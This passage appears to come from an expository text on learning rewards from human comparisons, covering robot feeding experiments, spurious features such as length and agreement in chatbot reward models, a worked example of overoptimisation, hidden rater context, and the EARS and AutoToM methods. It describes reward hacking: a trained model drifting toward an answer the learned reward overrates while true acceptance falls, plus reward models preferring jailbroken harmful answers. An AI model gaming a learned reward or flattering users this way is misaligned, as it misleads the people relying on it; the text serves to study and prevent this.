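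More accurate rewards did not reliably lead to better behaviour, either. In one comparison, rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards learned from less data, with 98.5% accuracy. When a simulated rater chose inconsistently, following the noisy choice rule with β = 1, the robot did far worse than with a perfectly consistent rater, even though the network was at least as accurate on test data.

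Even the distance between the learned and true rewards can be misleading, because it depends on the situations in which it is measured. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels in the recorded situations, but farther from it in the situations the trained robots reached.

Tien and colleagues also removed a relevant input from the reward network in a separate version of the feeding task. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the network could observe the food, and 4.0% of the time when it could not. Without that input, the network relied more on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and on a joint angle and two motor commands that did not affect the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that received the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing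 the food, so the network needed that input to learn the right reward even though the robot didn't need it to act well.

The scratching task is the clearest evidence that a network may not find the features by itself. The robot did not learn to scratch even after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs, used perfect labels, and included every quantity that the true reward depended on. It did much better once they added an input recording whether the robot had just completed a scratch, which the network could in principle have computed from its other inputs.

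These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. Tien and colleagues selected tasks that exhibited it, used a formula to label the comparisons, and gave their standard network only two small hidden layers. They also collected all the comparisons before training the robot. They recommend collecting feedback in rounds instead, because comparisons that include the spinning arm would directly contradict the reward for speed. They also tried a simpler remedy, penalising the robot for leaving the recorded situations, but its performance got even worse.

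### Length, style and agreement

The reward models used to train chatbots are much larger networks that learn from the same kind of comparison. People choose between two answers to a prompt, and engineers use those choices to fit a network that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward network has usually been trained on a large amount of text before it is fitted to comparisons, so it can represent far more features than a robot's reward network can, including more that could stand in for what people value.

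For example, a network that has trouble judging thoroughness can predict many choices from length, because thorough answers tend to be long. Headings and a confident tone may also accompany careful work. Agreement with the user can serve as a proxy for accuracy, because people are right about most things they mention in a question. The answer that agrees with them is therefore usually more accurate, except when they state something false.

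But raters may like long or flattering answers. A reward model that gives credit for length would then describe the raters correctly, even if the company wanted something else from them. More comparisons from the same source do not help much to separate the two explanations. An engineer could instead pad some answers without adding content, and show the original and padded versions to both the raters and the reward model. If the padded version gets a higher score but raters don't prefer it, length is a stand-in for something else they value. Like placing the laptop at random in the kitchen, padding the answers breaks the link between the two features.

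### How training can lower true acceptance

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* contains a small example of what happens when a language model optimises such a reward. It splits the learned reward of an answer into two parts,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature, and α is the share of the reward that measures the right thing. Here α is 0.6, and s could be length.

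| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward looks good before training. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from this distribution, because most pairs consist of A and B, and it is wrong only about C, which is rare.

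Training increases the expected reward but charges a penalty λ for moving away from the original model. The best new probabilities are

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/λ),

where π₀(z) is the original probability of answer z. This has the same form as the noisy choice rule, with 1/λ in place of β, except that each answer also keeps a factor for how common it was before. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The formula gives these results:

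| λ | Share of answer C | Average learned reward | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Moderate training helps, because it mostly replaces B with A. Stronger training replaces A with C, and true acceptance falls far below its starting point. The learned reward rises throughout, so an engineer who tracks only that reward would miss the decline. Asking people to rate a sample of new answers during training would reveal it.

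The paper suggests keeping λ larger as a precaution. It also discusses leaving the language model unchanged and choosing among several sampled answers, which makes it easier to change objectives later. This does not remove the error if the choice relies on the same reward. With 50 samples, at least one is C about 64% of the time, and C is then chosen.

### Raters as a missing feature

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who compared the answers or what instructions they had. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input. Increasing the network's capacity cannot recover this information, because when two raters disagree about the same pair of answers, the network receives identical inputs with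 opposite labels.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose, with invented values, that this information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

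Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and the data are unlimited, the scores learned by the standard method rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats another. This voting rule depends on how often people prefer an answer but depends little on how much they care. It also gives raters who want to influence the result a reason to misreport their preferences.

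If the hidden context adds independent random variation with the same distribution to every answer's value, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Similarly, omitting an unrelated feature from the logit model left the relative sizes of the remaining weights unchanged. The rankings can differ if the hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

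Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives each answer a mean and a variance, and another gives a probability to each of several fixed values. Answers on which hidden context has a strong effect should get a wide range. A summary measure is

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

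It is near 1 if the text explains almost all the variation in value, and lower if hidden context explains much of it.

The researchers tested this on a public data set in which raters were asked which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. The reward models' inputs did not indicate which question the raters had received. The table also gives results for *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

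| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness | r², mean and variance | r², fixed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

(The jailbreak and agreement columns are for ordinary reward models.)

Both versions of r² fell when the researchers mixed the two kinds of comparison, so the method detected that information was missing. But r² has no natural threshold, since a value of 0.53 indicates mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a rater's random errors as hidden context, so a low r², like a low β, may come from careless raters. Nor does r² show what information is missing. To find out, someone has to guess a candidate, such as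 the instructions, add it to the model's input and check whether r² rises.

The estimated ranges can still make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the fixed-values version preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Without this cautious scoring, it preferred the harmful answer for 32.1%. The cautious version's agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower than the ordinary model's. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores.

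### Asking a language model for the features

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so it might suggest considerations that a designer forgets. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses this knowledge in a method called EARS. One copy of Gemini 3 plays a person with a stake in the task, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want, decide which objectives the available data can measure, and write each of those objectives as a short program. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, the resulting features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

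EARS then learns the weights from comparisons between imagined outcomes. Each outcome is a set of feature values drawn at random from plausible ranges, and each comparison is a judgment of which of two outcomes is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, to keep the comparisons manageable. The method never has to run a policy in the real world or a simulator, which matters when a bad insulin dose could hurt someone.

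The researchers tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 simulated trajectories, on a scale from −1 (the reverse of the true order) to 1 (a perfect match). In the most practical test, a language model answered the comparisons after reading the kind of description of the goals that a careful person could have written. The alternative was to have a language model write the whole reward from the same description.

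For insulin doses that minimise health risks, EARS scored 0.85 and direct prompting scored 0.27. When the reward also counted the cost of treatment, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. EARS did clearly worse than direct prompting on traffic when the goal combined speed with safe distances, scoring close to zero compared with 0.27. Longer instructions did not reliably improve direct prompting. On the health-risk reward, it scored 0.16 with no description of the goal, 0.27 with the realistic description, and 0.21 with a very detailed description based on the code of the true reward.

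These scores have the same weakness as held-out accuracy. If we ignore ties, a score of 0.95, which EARS reached on some tasks, means that 97.5% of pairs are in the right order. The feeding robot's reward was just as accurate on its own test. The 500 trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may not include the behaviour of a policy that exploits errors in the learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that training policies on these tasks is resource-intensive and that they wanted to measure the reward itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether policies trained on the learned rewards would exploit such errors.

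The study also had no human participants, so the researchers don't know whether people can judge imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. EARS needs many more calls to a language model than direct prompting. Its features can only use what the environment records. For example, if patients mind how often they have to inject themselves but the data don't record injections, the language model can mention injection frequency but cannot write a feature for it.

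### Choosing the variables of a Theory of Mind model

*AutoToM* applies a similar idea to beliefs and goals. It answers questions about a person in a story or video by building a Theory of Mind model for each question. A language model extracts what happened, proposes values for the person's hidden mental states, and estimates how likely each action would be given those values. AutoToM then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

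It begins with as few mental variables as possible and considers only the latest moment. It then decides whether to add a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind, using the score

U = −H − α|M|.

H is the *entropy* of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. |M| is the number of hidden variables, and α is the penalty for each. The program adds the variable that raises the score most. If the score stays below a threshold, the program includes an earlier moment and tries again.

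In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her noticing. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The initial model has variables for what she observed and what she believes, and it gives each answer a probability of 50%. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the two variables is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. The program then adds her goal and the fact that she has started arranging the bouquet, which suggests that she thinks the roses are fine.

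Across five sets of test questions, the program answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, answered 63.4% correctly when asked directly. Models whose variables the researchers had chosen by hand reached 82.7%, less than two points above the program, which chooses variables automatically. The program's advantage over GPT-4o was largest on questions with long contexts (75.5% against 44.0%) and smallest on a set of short stories (86.9% against 82.4%). GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how much current language models would benefit.

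Each answer takes several calls to the language model. The program discards unlikely values early, and without this step it used 53% more text for about the same accuracy. The researchers report three kinds of mistake: the language model proposes irrelevant values, it misjudges probabilities when several values are similar, and the program sometimes fails to add a variable that matters.

The scoring rule makes that last mistake hard to catch, because it rewards confidence and doesn't measure how well the model explains the person's behaviour. With the penalties in Kavya's story, a model with three hidden variables passes the threshold once it gives one of two answers a probability of about 67%, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the program is inferring what the person at the kitchen table wants to protect, and the language model proposes only the laptop and the tabletop. If the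 cup stays well away from both the laptop and the person's body, the program becomes nearly certain that the answer is the laptop and stops, without having considered the body.

A language model that reads a description of the scene would probably also propose the person's body as a feature, since it is common knowledge that people don't like hot coffee near their face. Human designers know this too, but the program can apply the knowledge to each new scene. The test questions are weak evidence of how well it handles less obvious motives, because each question specifies which mental state to infer, and the story usually contains the relevant facts.

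A better rule would also use the probability of the observed actions under each model, as Baker and colleagues did when they compared explanations for the aliens' paths.
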